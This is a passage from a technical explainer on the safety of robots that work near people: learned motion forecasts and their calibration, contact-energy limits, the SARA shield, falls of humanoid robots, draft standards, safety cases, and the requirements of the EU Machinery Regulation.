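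There is little evidence that the monitors help here, though they should if a forbidden entry looks unfamiliar. The image monitor was almost perfect at telling the usual images of people from pictures of tigers, and the movement monitor did nearly as well with recordings whose frames the researchers had shuffled. But a worker crouching under a table is much more like the training data than a tiger is. In the main test, the monitors caught only 2 of the 436 failed forecasts, and the other 434 came from inputs that looked ordinary.

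Hossain and colleagues had somewhat better results with a different warning signal. The 10% of cases with the highest warning scores had 1.79 times the average error. But leaving those cases out reduced the average error by only about 9%, and the researchers warn against treating the score as a universal detector of unfamiliar inputs.

The 2026 pipeline also does not handle people entering or leaving, which the researchers defer to future work. It assumes that exactly one person is present the whole time. Its first forecast needs two seconds of poses, during which someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres. Until that forecast is ready, the cell needs some other protection, such as a scanner at the boundary.

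### Using forecasts without relying on them for safety

The case for prediction is that worst-case bounds slow robots down. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured this effect in a packing cell where a UR5e arm reduced its speed in steps as the operator came closer. When the arm chose at random which box to fill next, it averaged 60% of its normal speed.

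But in the same experiment, the researchers recovered much of the lost time without changing the safety function. They trained a network on about 90 minutes of recordings to predict how much the safety system would slow the arm on the way to each box. The arm then went to the box with the smallest predicted slowdown. This cut the time per task by 25%, from 24.7 to 18.6 seconds, and by 19% in a second version of the job. Choosing the box farthest from the operator's current position hardly helped, so the gain came from prediction.

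If this network is wrong, the arm picks a bad box and loses a few seconds, so nobody has to show that it is right 99.99% of the time. It relies on people repeating their work in much the same way, and in the experiment the operator pressed a button at the start of each operation to indicate what they were doing.

Scheduling can't help when the robot has only one thing to do, or when its job is to hold a part while the worker fastens it. Smaller human sets are most valuable in these jobs, and the worker also spends far more than 2.3 minutes an hour within reach. The configuration in the first row of the pipeline's results is an attractive compromise here. It uses the cameras to find the person but still assumes they may move at 2 metres per second in any direction. It therefore depends on learned perception, but not on a learned forecast of what the worker will do next.

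### People who change because the robot changed

Exchangeability is hardest to defend when people respond to the robot. Suppose an arm has always stopped a metre from the worker, and an engineer uses recordings from that period to calibrate smaller prediction regions. The arm now passes 40 centimetres from the worker, who may lean away, hurry to finish first, or get used to the arm and reach past it. The recordings contain none of these reactions, so the new regions can become invalid once the robot uses them.

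Binny and Dixit simulated this effect with vehicles that planned their paths around one another. With three vehicles, regions calibrated once to miss 10% of positions missed 40.4% after the vehicles began to use them. With two vehicles, the regions missed only 0.3% against a target of 15%, and were so conservative that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. An engineer therefore can't assume that an outdated calibration is still safe.

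To fix this, they run the system, record what happens, recalibrate and repeat. After four rounds, the three-vehicle miss rate fell to 11.0%, or to 7.1% if they also retrained the forecasting model each round. Without retraining, the regions started to change again after further rounds, so it isn't safe to stop checking once the regions seem to have settled.

Recalibration is always one step behind, because the data describe how people reacted to the previous version of the robot. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin for this. If *r* is the current radius and *q* is the smaller radius that the latest data support, the next radius is

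(*q* + *κr*)/(1 + *κ*)

where *κ* describes how strongly a change in the radius affects people's movements, by way of the robot's behaviour. With a current radius of 1 metre, a measured 0.6 metres and *κ* = 0.25, the next radius is 0.68 metres. The extra 8 centimetres allow for people reacting to a robot that now comes closer.

In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, this method kept the pedestrian inside the region at the 90% target rate. A region that the researchers calibrated once and never updated almost never contained the pedestrian's whole path. Recalibrating without the margin did just as badly in the first rounds but recovered later. These results are a strong argument for making changes in a factory in small steps. But the guarantee requires a true upper limit on how strongly people react, and nobody has measured one for factory workers. It also requires a first radius that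 is already safe. Each update in the simulation used 1,000 runs.

Some shifts come from conditions that a sensor can measure, such as how many people are in the aisle. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative model to produce artificial movement data for the condition the robot currently observes. The method calibrates on those data and enlarges the region to allow for differences between artificial and real movements. It too was tested only in simulation. It could suit a cell that gets crowded when work crews change over, but it could not account for a change that no sensor registers, such as a worker's growing trust in the arm.

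A simpler family of methods enlarges the predicted region after each miss, when a person moves outside it, and shrinks it after a run of successes. Rahaman and colleagues object that this controls only the average miss rate over time. Many misses can still occur in one morning even if the average for the month is acceptable, and enlarging the region after a miss doesn't protect the worker who has already moved outside it.

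A robot's caution also limits what it can learn about people. Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated robots that updated a model of a person while moving around them. A robot that kept its distance soon predicted the person very well, because it hardly affected them. But its model predicted poorly in new situations, because the robot had never observed how the person reacts to a robot nearby. A robot that deliberately went closer learned a better model, but its safety controller intervened about 20 times in 100 time steps, compared with about once for the distant robot. Those interventions made the learned model somewhat worse, unless the person reacted to the robot from far enough away.

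A factory that collects data under worst-case protection has much the same problem as the distant robot, because its recordings can be plentiful and accurate without showing what people do when the arm comes closer. The forecasts are easy to check, though, since the cameras record where the hand actually is 0.4 seconds later. A cell could count how often its forecasts miss and return to the 2-metres-per-second sets whenever the miss rate rises. This would catch a gradual change in how people work, but the switch would come too late to protect the first person who does something new.

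## Planning for contact and for robots that cannot simply stop

If a forecast is wrong or a scanner misses someone, a moving arm may touch a person. Some jobs also require the arm to be within a worker's reach. Under separation monitoring, a robot that holds a heavy panel while a worker fastens it would stand still for most of the shift. Power and force limiting lets it keep working by making any contact too gentle to cause injury.

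A robot arm only has to move slowly when someone is near. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, used a depth camera to track an operator who repeatedly replaced an object in a robot's workspace. The arm moved at up to 1 metre per second, slowed to 0.42 metres per second when a tracked part of the operator's body came too close, and stopped only for the head. This gave the best performance of the arrangements they compared, but a factory could not have relied on the tracking because it was not safety-rated.

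### The energy in a contact

A mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of ½*mv*². A robot with a moving mass of 5 kilograms therefore has 2.5 joules at 1.0 metre per second and 0.625 joules at 0.5. Thumm and colleagues, in their 2024 work on shields, used blunt-contact limits of 0.49 joules for a hand and 1.3 for a lower arm, taken from the final draft of ISO 10218-2. The robot exceeds both limits at the higher speed, and slowing to the lower speed brings it within the limit for the lower arm but not for the hand.

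If the gripper picks up a 3-kilogram workpiece, the energy at 0.5 metres per second rises to 1.0 joule, about twice the limit for the hand. Solving the formula for speed gives *v* = √(2*T*/*m*), where *T* is the energy limit:

| Contact | Energy limit | Highest speed, 5 kg | Highest speed, 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower arm, blunt | 1.3 J | 0.72 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Hand, blunt | 0.49 J | 0.44 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
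| Face, blunt | 0.11 J | 0.21 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Hand clamped by a sharp edge | 0.02 J | 0.09 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

A program that is safe with an empty gripper may therefore be unsafe when the robot carries a part back. The designer can assume the heaviest load all the time, or let the speed depend on the load, in which case the safety argument also has to cover the sensor that weighs the load.

The *m* in the formula is the *effective mass*, which is how heavy the arm effectively is in a collision. It depends on the arm's pose, the direction of the blow and which part of the arm makes contact. ISO's simplest method uses half the robot's total mass, but Thumm and colleagues cite experiments that contradict this. They calculate the energy from the arm's pose, the masses of its links and the speeds of the joints between the base and the point of contact.

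ISO's draft also has a reduced-speed mode, which treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. At that speed, contact with an effective mass of more than about 3.5 kilograms exceeds the limit for the face. A speed cap is easy to check, but it is not enough for a heavy arm or a sharp tool.

### Free impact and clamping

A hand in open space recoils when the arm hits it, but a hand trapped against a table can't. For a free hand, the energy available to squeeze the tissue is roughly

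½ × *m*<sub>r</sub>*m*<sub>h</sub>/(*m*<sub>r</sub> + *m*<sub>h</sub>) × *v*²

where *m*<sub>r</sub> and *m*<sub>h</sub> are the effective masses of the robot and the hand, and *v* is the speed at which they approach each other. ISO puts the hand at 0.6 kilograms. A 5-kilogram arm at 1 metre per second then delivers only about 0.27 joules to a free hand at rest, while a clamped hand may have to absorb all 2.5. The 3-kilogram workpiece hardly changes the first figure, which becomes 0.28 joules, but it raises the second to 4.0.

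This calculation leaves out the motors, which is reasonable for a short blow, but in a clamp the motors keep pushing. ISO therefore distinguishes a *transient* phase, the first half second, from the *quasi-static* phase that follows. An arm that stops when it detects contact can limit the later squeezing, but it usually reacts too late to reduce the first peak much, so it has to be moving slowly enough before contact. Stopping may also leave the hand trapped, so the arm needs to back off or let the worker push it away.

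A person's own movement adds energy to a contact, and a limit based only on the robot's speed does not account for it. A hand that jerks at 2 metres per second hits a stationary arm of the same effective mass with about 1.1 joules, more than twice the energy limit, and no controller can prevent that. If the arm is moving towards the hand at 0.44 metres per second, the highest speed in the table for a blunt contact with a hand, the energy is about 1.6 joules.

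### Where the limits come from

Most studies have used blunt objects on body parts that could not move away, and recorded when people began to feel pain. Thumm and colleagues conclude that the results seem to confirm ISO's limits but vary widely between studies.

Pain is also subjective. If a limit sat exactly at the median pain threshold, half of all workers would feel pain before the robot reached that limit, and a designer can't know whether the workers on shift will be among them. A cell with frequent contacts therefore needs more margin than one where contact happens once a year.

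It would be unethical to cut volunteers to find out when skin breaks, so the limits for sharp tools rest on less direct evidence. Experiments on tissue found that ISO's limits are too high to prevent skin damage when an edged tool clamps a body part. A later study of free contacts found critical skin injuries only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher. Thumm and colleagues used both results to set their own limits, assuming that human skin behaves like the skin of dewclaws, the small vestigial toes of some animals. For a sharp edge against a hand, they allow 0.02 joules when the hand is clamped and 0.375 joules in a free contact.

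In a free contact with a hand, the shield's limit is, oddly, higher for a wedge-shaped tool (2.0 joules) than for a blunt one (0.49 joules). This is probably because the wedge limit is based on skin damage, while the blunt limit, which comes from ISO, is cautious enough to account for pain. A contact that the shield correctly classifies as within its limits could therefore still hurt a worker. An employer who promises workers that contact won't hurt needs a stricter limit than one that only prevents broken skin.

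### Measuring a contact on the finished cell

The calculation needs checking on the real robot. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and pressures* (ISO/PAS 5672, 2023) describes how to do this with an instrument that takes the place of the body part. It has separate methods for impact and for pinching and crushing. In an impact test, the instrument can be movable, so that it recoils roughly as a free limb would. If it is fixed, the tester has to convert the reading.

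The force and pressure of a contact both matter. A force of 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres gives a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre, but the same force through a corner of half a square centimetre gives 200. A force sensor alone would not distinguish a padded gripper from the corner of a metal bracket.

To compare such a measurement with an energy limit, engineers can treat the body part as a spring. The peak force is then

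*F* = √(2*KT*)

where *K* is the stiffness of the body part and *T* the energy. With an illustrative stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, 0.49 joules corresponds to about 270 newtons. A body part half as stiff would receive about 190 newtons from the same energy.

ISO/PAS 5672 applies to professional robots in industry and services. It does not cover friction, shearing or falls, or how to find contact hazards. If nobody has considered that a worker might crouch under the table for a dropped part, the tester will not place the instrument where that worker's head would be.

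### A shield that permits gentle contact

Unlike the first shield that Thumm and Althoff built, the 2024 version, *SARA shield*, lets the arm keep moving where a contact is possible, provided that the energy is low enough. For each robot link and body part, it approves the motion in any of these cases:

- The two can't touch.
- They can touch, the body part can't become trapped, and the link's energy is below the limit for free contact.
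- The body part could become trapped, and the link's energy is below the limit for clamping.

If any link fails at any time during the motion, the whole motion fails and the arm brakes, as with the earlier shield.

The difficult part is deciding whether someone could get trapped between the robot and a fixed object, such as the table, or between two robot links. The shield first checks whether the body part could reach both surfaces. It then rules out gaps wider than the body part, and links that are moving away from the other surface. Checking only the closest point on a link would be a mistake, because one end can move away from the table while the other swings down towards it.

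If both of a worker's hands could be between the arm and the table, the gap might be wide enough for either hand alone but too narrow for both. The shield therefore treats touching body parts as one thicker part and applies the lowest clamping limit among them.

The proof for the shield uses body dimensions that 95% of people don't exceed, and assumes that somebody tells the system when an unusually large person works at the robot. That assumption is a weak point in an otherwise careful argument, because a company is most likely to forget this step for temporary workers and visitors.

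To measure the effect on productivity, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five jobs, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stopped arm. They then simulated how far an arm with a sharp tool would have got along its path under each safety method, compared with an arm that had no shield:

| Method | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
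| Always move at 0.25 m/s or less | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last possible moment (the earlier shield) | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield, separating free contact from clamping | 92.5% |

The second and fourth methods would not be safe with a sharp tool. With a blunt tool, SARA shield again reached 82.3% when it treated every contact as clamping, and 92.6% when it did not. That gain is puzzling, because the limits for a blunt tool are the same for both kinds of contact.

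The people in the recordings had no moving robot to react to, but the results were similar in a live test, at 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for the earlier shield. The advantage over stopping is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on the details.

One of the team's two tests of contact energy covered clamping. The arm pressed against a force-measuring device with each of four tool shapes, at settings that imitated five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. The team entered the body part's position by hand, so the test covered the robot's braking and energy calculation but not the tracking of a person.

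In the free-contact tests, the robot arm hit a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kilograms, a range that includes the effective masses of a human forearm and a whole arm. The team set energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 joules and calculated the transferred energy from the height of the pendulum's swing, as mass times gravity times height. The transferred energy was below the limit in every test.

The pendulum's swing can't show that the arm stayed below the energy limit. It gives only a minimum for the arm's energy, because the pendulum can't gain more energy than the arm had. With the lightest pendulum, even a perfectly elastic collision would transfer only about two-thirds of that energy. The swing also leaves out the energy that deforms the surfaces, which in a person would cause bruising. Thumm and colleagues noticed that the readings fell well short at higher speeds and suggested that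 the contact may not have been elastic.

The proof also assumes that the person doesn't actively move into a hurtful contact, which is a gap when someone flinches or enters a forbidden area. The reachable sets allow a hand to go anywhere at up to 1.6 metres per second, but the energy check counts only the robot's motion. If a worker jerks an elbow towards the arm, the proof accounts for where the elbow could be but not for the energy its movement adds to the collision.

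### When a halt makes the robot fall

SARA shield can always resort to stopping the robot, because an arm bolted to a table stays in place when its brakes engage. But a humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls over if it loses power.

Agility Robotics ran into this problem with an early safety system for Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. The company's *Built for the Real World* reports that it added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if communication with the controller failed, which created a new risk of injury to people nearby.

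Agility then added an onboard safety computer and a *category 1 stop*, which brings a machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors stay on until the robot can stop without falling over. The safety computer provides functions at performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. That rating applies to the safety functions and doesn't measure how often the robot falls.

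Falls need separate treatment. If a 65-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 510 joules, roughly a thousand times the limit for blunt contact with a hand. Only part of this energy would reach a person, but slowing the robot's arms would not reduce the energy released. If the robot is 1.75 metres tall and takes about a second to hit the floor, someone who starts 3.35 metres away and walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second could be under it when it lands.

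Even a controlled halt takes space. In the simplest model of balance, a walking robot can stop in one step only if its foot lands a distance of

*v*√(*h*/*g*)

ahead of its centre of mass, where *v* is its speed, *h* the height of its centre of mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second and a height of 0.9 metres, that is 30 centimetres. If a dropped part or a worker's foot is in that spot, the robot has to find another step or fall.

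### What can replace the full stop in a proof

Any proof like the one for the verified stop needs a set of safe states. The robot must be able to reach one of them before anyone gets hurt, from every motion the shield approves, and must then stay safe there whatever people do.

For a humanoid, the best candidate is probably a sitting or kneeling posture that it can hold without power. If getting into that posture takes two seconds, a person's hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 4 metres in that time, compared with about 20 centimetres while the light arm in the earlier example brakes. A shield that required the robot to sit down before anyone could possibly touch it would keep it sitting for much of a busy shift.

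Standing still is quicker, but it is safe only while the battery, motors, sensors and balance software keep working, so a dangerous failure in any of them counts towards PFH_D. If a neural network keeps the robot balanced, the safety argument must cover that network, which it could leave out for an arm with brakes. The shield also can't freeze one arm without considering the rest of the body, because stopping a moving arm may upset the robot's balance.

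Standing also fails the second property if a person can push the robot over. Thumm and Althoff counted a worker walking into a stopped arm as a safe collision. The same collision might make a standing humanoid fall on the worker, or on a colleague behind the robot.

Wheeled robots with a stable base don't fall when they halt, but they can block people's way. If a robot 0.8 metres wide makes a protective stop in the middle of an aisle 1.2 metres wide, it leaves 20 centimetres on each side, a gap that none of the ten men in the German tests of protective fields could get through. If it stops against one side of the aisle, it leaves 40 centimetres, which a person can pass through sideways but which is too narrow to be an escape route for a group of people in a fire.

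A stop can also trap someone. If the robot has pushed a worker against a storage rack, locking its wheels keeps the worker there. Reversing a little would help, unless somebody is standing behind the robot. A brake release that lets colleagues push the robot away doesn't depend on the robot's sensors, but someone nearby must know how to use it.

A proof for a mobile robot therefore can't count a stationary position as safe if it blocks an exit or keeps the robot pressing against a person. The planner could let the robot enter a narrow passage only when it can get all the way through, but a person may still step in front of it halfway. So either the layout has to provide another way out, or the safety argument has to rely on people being able to move the robot.

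### Standards for robots that balance

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance. In June 2026 the standard, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft, the stage at which national committees comment.

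It applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access. It covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, as ISO 10218 does for robot arms. It excludes robots that a person drives remotely and some dangerous loads, such as molten metal. Part 1 covers the robot, and a later Part 2 will cover its integration into a workplace. The split matters because the manufacturer can show how Digit sits down, but only the integrator knows whether it will be in front of a fire exit when it does.

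Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) reports that work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication in about mid-2028. Novanta, a member of the working group, says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. That leaves room for new designs, but buyers will find it harder to compare humanoids if each maker proves safety differently. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt the standard in Europe. In the United States, Agility is also helping to write a technical report on the same class of robots, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108.

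ISO has a working draft of a separate standard for mobile robots that don't need to balance. ISO 25785-1 does not cover humanoids in shops or homes. ISO's revised standard for service robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached its final draft by June 2026 and sets requirements for physical contact between people and robots.

China is moving faster on national standards. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). They would include standards for testing, capability grading and safety governance. By October the market regulator had approved six national standards, including one on how humanoids perceive their environment, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards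 for Humanoid Robots* (2026). A perception standard is relevant to detecting people, but the number of standards is little guide to how a robot should behave when its balance fails.

### What humanoids do when someone approaches

Until recently, Agility kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers so that nobody could approach. In *Built for the Real World*, published before its latest model came out, Agility called its next goal *cooperative safety*, in which the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance. Melonee Wise, then at Agility, contrasted this in Tech Briefs with collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can touch the same object at the same time. She said that no humanoid was yet cooperatively safe, and listed payload control, safety responses and human detection among the unsolved problems. In ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?*,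 Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, likewise said that no humanoid was certified to work outside a protected area.

In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it stops or sits down to avoid a collision, and gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) adds that it can also step out of the way. In Agility's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A lower posture is a sensible response for a machine that might otherwise fall on someone.

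The robot's response depends on the kind of human presence it detects, so safety relies partly on learned perception. Agility runs the detection on an onboard Nvidia computer and proposes measuring how often the AI fails and monitoring the AI after deployment. A buyer should ask how reliably the robot detects a crouching worker, how long the robot takes to sit down, and what happens to its load as it does. Digit 5 can carry 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms), and a load that heavy would release more than 200 joules if dropped from one metre.

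Agility can also draw on more than 65,000 hours of operation across its fleet. But a barrier between robot and worker prevents most of the encounters that Digit 5 will have to handle. The total is also too small to demonstrate functional safety at performance level d from operating hours alone, which would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure.

Public evidence of humanoids hurting people is harder to interpret. Agility refers to demonstrations in which robots accidentally bump into or strike people, including around children, and blames manufacturers that have not prioritized safety. It gives no dates, injuries or names, and it competes with those manufacturers, so its account is a reason to investigate particular cases but doesn't show how common they are. An incident report would be much more useful if it recorded whether the robot was under remote control, what its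 safety system detected, and whether its motion, its fall or its attempt to stop hurt the person.

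## Building and judging the safety case

Before a robot cell starts work, someone has to decide whether the evidence shows it is safe enough. A *safety case*, also called an assurance case, is the written argument for that decision. It states what the system must not do and under which conditions, and links each claim to its evidence. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for building safety cases, describes them as an explicit way to justify a system's safety in its operating context and to assess how much confidence that justification deserves.

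Writing the argument down helps because gaps between good pieces of evidence are easy to miss, such as a restart that nobody has checked.

### A case for the example cell

Suppose a neural network now controls the arm in the example cell, while the fences, low scanner, speed cap and protective stop are still conventional. The top claim is that the moving arm never touches anyone, whatever the network commands, as long as people behave in one of the ways in the human model. Six smaller claims support it:

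| Claim | Assumption about people | Main evidence | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human model contains what people do here | New staff and new jobs bring no new behaviour | Task analysis, recordings, interviews | Other claims may not cover the new behaviour |
| The scanner detects everyone who enters | People walk in through the open side | Walk-in tests, checks of the fences | The arm keeps moving |
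| The arm stops before anyone reaches it | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | Distance calculation, stopping test | The margin shrinks |
| The arm never restarts with someone inside | Whoever presses reset looks first | Model checking, inspection of blind corners | The arm may start beside a colleague |
| The network can't override the stop or the speed cap | None | Proof or code inspection, tests with deliberately bad commands | Does not apply |
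| The safety equipment rarely fails | Nobody defeats it | Performance-level assessment, inspections | A safeguard may be missing for months |

The last column matters because some broken assumptions are much more dangerous than others. The scanner's trigger distance, calculated earlier, is 2.11 metres for someone walking at 1.6 metres per second. A person who runs in at 3 metres per second uses up another 0.56 metres. But 1.12 metres of the trigger distance is an allowance for an outstretched arm, so the robot still stops in time for a runner who is upright or reaching up to 0.56 metres ahead. Someone who climbs over the back fence has no margin, because nothing there triggers a stop. The designer of this cell should therefore probably raise the fence before moving the scanner's trigger point farther out.

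Each kind of evidence suits only some of these claims. Observing a behaviour is a good reason to add it to the human model, but not having observed it is a poor reason to leave it out. Engineers can calculate the stopping distance once they have measured the stopping time in physical tests and justified the speed. They can prove that the restart logic is correct and that the network cannot override the stop, because they can list every input to that software, but they cannot prove that workers never run.

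Search is best for trying to refute a claim. If the simulation is accurate, one simulated worker who reaches round the fence and touches the arm refutes the second claim. Statistics suit events that happen often enough to count, such as a sensor missing someone who enters in the ordinary way, but are of little use for behaviour that nobody has recorded.

### Questions for an assessor

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the main criticisms of the approach, along with a lack of guidance on building effective arguments and difficulty in capturing uncertainty. The assessor should therefore be someone else, with the job of looking for ways in which the argument could be wrong. These questions are a reasonable place to start, in this order:

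1. **Is forbidden entry in the human model?** A good answer lists the reasons people go in, such as a dropped part or a jam, and the safeguard for each. "We train workers not to go in" is a bad answer. It is also weak in law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the new Machinery Regulation, tells manufacturers to remove hazards first, then add protective measures, and only then turn to warnings and training.
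2. **Who checked the speed bound?** The assessor should expect a name, a date and measurements from this cell, with separate figures for walking, reaching and clearing faults. A bad answer cites only ISO 13855, whose values don't cover running.
3. **Was the test population like the workforce?** It's a bad sign if the testers were the engineers who built the cell, because they know where the scanner is and tend to walk in upright. Random selection can fail too. If 5% of workers wear clothing that the sensor hardly detects, a random group of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them. The team should recruit difficult cases deliberately.
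4. **Does the safety function depend on a learned component?** One way to find out is to ask whether the argument would still hold if the network produced random output. A reply that quotes the network's accuracy is a bad sign, because accuracy wouldn't matter if the safety function were independent. Some dependencies are easy to miss, such as a network that tells a conventional filter which object to ignore.
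5. **What triggers reassessment?** A good answer names specific events and thresholds, and a person with the authority to stop the cell. "We review it every year" is a bad answer for a network that the company retrains every month.

### Why a low PFH_D does not earn a performance level

Suppose the answer to the fourth question is yes, because a camera and a neural network trigger the protective stop. The developers calculate a PFH_D of 0.0000005, which is comfortably within the range for performance level d. They still can't claim level d, because ISO 13849-1 has requirements besides the failure rate:

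- **Architecture:** Level d needs a second channel or regular automatic testing. In the standard's category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required this category too, but as IBF Solutions explains, the 2025 edition has largely dropped the blanket rule.
- **Diagnostics:** The designer estimates the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. Anything below 60% counts as none.
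- **Common-cause failures:** One event, such as a power surge, may disable both channels. Designers score their precautions on a checklist and need at least 65 points out of 100.
- **Systematic faults:** These are errors in the design or software, which are there from the first day and return whenever the same conditions do. A calculation based on worn-out parts doesn't include them, so developers have to control them through reviews, testing and careful handling of changes.

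Learned perception has trouble with all four. A second camera and computer protect against a broken cable, but if both computers run the same network, they will miss the same crouching worker. Two different networks may not be much better if their training images were similar. Suppose each network misses 1 in 1,000 people who enter. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss the same person about once in a million entries. But if 5% of each network's misses have a cause that affects both, they will both miss about 1 person in 20,000, or fifty times as many. A different type of sensor is usually a better second channel than another camera.

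Diagnostics are hard because a network gives the same output when it overlooks a worker as when the floor is empty. In the 2026 camera pipeline from Thumm and colleagues, whose PFH_D bound fell just inside level d, the monitors caught 2 of 436 failed forecasts. That is less than 0.5%, far below 60%, although diagnostic coverage is measured slightly differently.

A network that never learned to recognize crouching people fails every time someone crouches, even though no component has broken. Its hourly failure rate therefore depends on how often people crouch. If the gripper starts dropping more parts, people crouch more often to pick them up, and the rate rises although the camera and computer haven't changed. A probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH_D) for learned perception thus always depends partly on the model of human behavior, and it may not be valid in another factory.

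### York's methods for systems that learn

The University of York has published two methods for building these arguments. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes one of them, AMLAS, as a set of safety-case patterns and a process for producing the evidence. Its six stages cover the machine learning component's role, its safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS is for models that learn offline from labelled examples, and its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness.

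AMLAS works well for a network that detects people in camera images. A performance requirement could limit the share of people within two metres that the network misses, and a robustness requirement could extend this limit to crouching workers, dark clothes and glare. The safety argument accounts for people through these requirements and the data, so if no requirement mentions crouching, the network can pass verification without ever being trained or tested on images of crouching workers. AMLAS doesn't directly fit controllers that learn by trial and error or those that keep learning in the factory.

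The other method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which draws heavily on it, describes eight stages that a team repeats as the design develops. The team derives the safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. The human model fits naturally into this analysis, because the team describes the workers before it decides what the network has to do. SACE also has a stage for operation outside the assumed context, such as when a visitor enters a cell that the team assessed for trained staff.

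The methods work best together. In the example cell, the SACE analysis might show that workers crouch to pick up dropped parts, so the arm must stop for a person in any posture. AMLAS would then turn this requirement into a detection rate for crouching people and a set of test images. Neither method can replace watching the cell, because SACE is for complex but *known* environments.

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case for a robot cell, so the useful public examples come from other machines. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS, which calls for 34 pieces of safety evidence, to the learned component of an emergency brake that stops a car for pedestrians. This component detects people, much as a camera system above a robot cell does. A factory team could borrow the structure of the argument but not the detection results, because workers may crouch under tables and pedestrians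 on a road usually don't. *ACCESS* includes a case for an autonomous underwater vehicle, with a formally verified model of its safety controller. The case is a good example of how to include a proof in a larger argument, though people are seldom close to such a vehicle.

### What European law requires in December 2026

European rules for robots are changing quickly, and three dates matter most:

| Date | Change |
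|---|---|
| 7 September 2026 | The 2025 editions of ISO 10218 gain legal standing under the old Machinery Directive |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation to apply |

ISO standards are voluntary, but if a company follows one that the EU has listed, authorities presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a *presumption of conformity*. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 in September, along with the 2024 edition of ISO 13855. It also repeals the entire list on 20 January 2027, so the robot standards will have had this status under the Directive for about four and a half months.

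IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reported on 21 October that the Commission expected to publish the first replacement list of standards before the end of 2026, and that the list would include most of the existing standards. Some may be listed with restrictions where they don't cover new requirements. Commission officials gave the example of a standard for plastics machinery, where the possible restrictions concerned the Regulation's sections on control systems and moving parts, among others. Those sections contain the rules on learning and shared space, so a robot integrator shouldn't assume that following ISO 10218-2 will be enough.

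For a cell like the example, ISO 10218-2:2025 requires a protective stop, measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse and validation of the finished application. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also requires that:

- foreseeable human errors during operation do not lead to hazardous situations
- the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators can change settings in a dangerous way, even during a learning phase
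- a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour stays within its defined task and movement space, and people can correct it at any time
- protection against contact takes account of people and machines sharing a space, including the psychological stress this may cause.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. But if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", they need a *notified body*, an independent organization authorized to assess products. Under this rule, a network that only moves a robot's arm doesn't need outside assessment, but a self-evolving network that controls when the arm stops does.

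The Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so manufacturers could argue that the term doesn't cover a network that no longer changes after training. That argument may not help them much, because devices that detect people are on a second list, and their manufacturers can avoid a notified body only by following harmonized standards that cover every relevant requirement. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) noted that harmonized standards for AI under the Regulation were not yet available.

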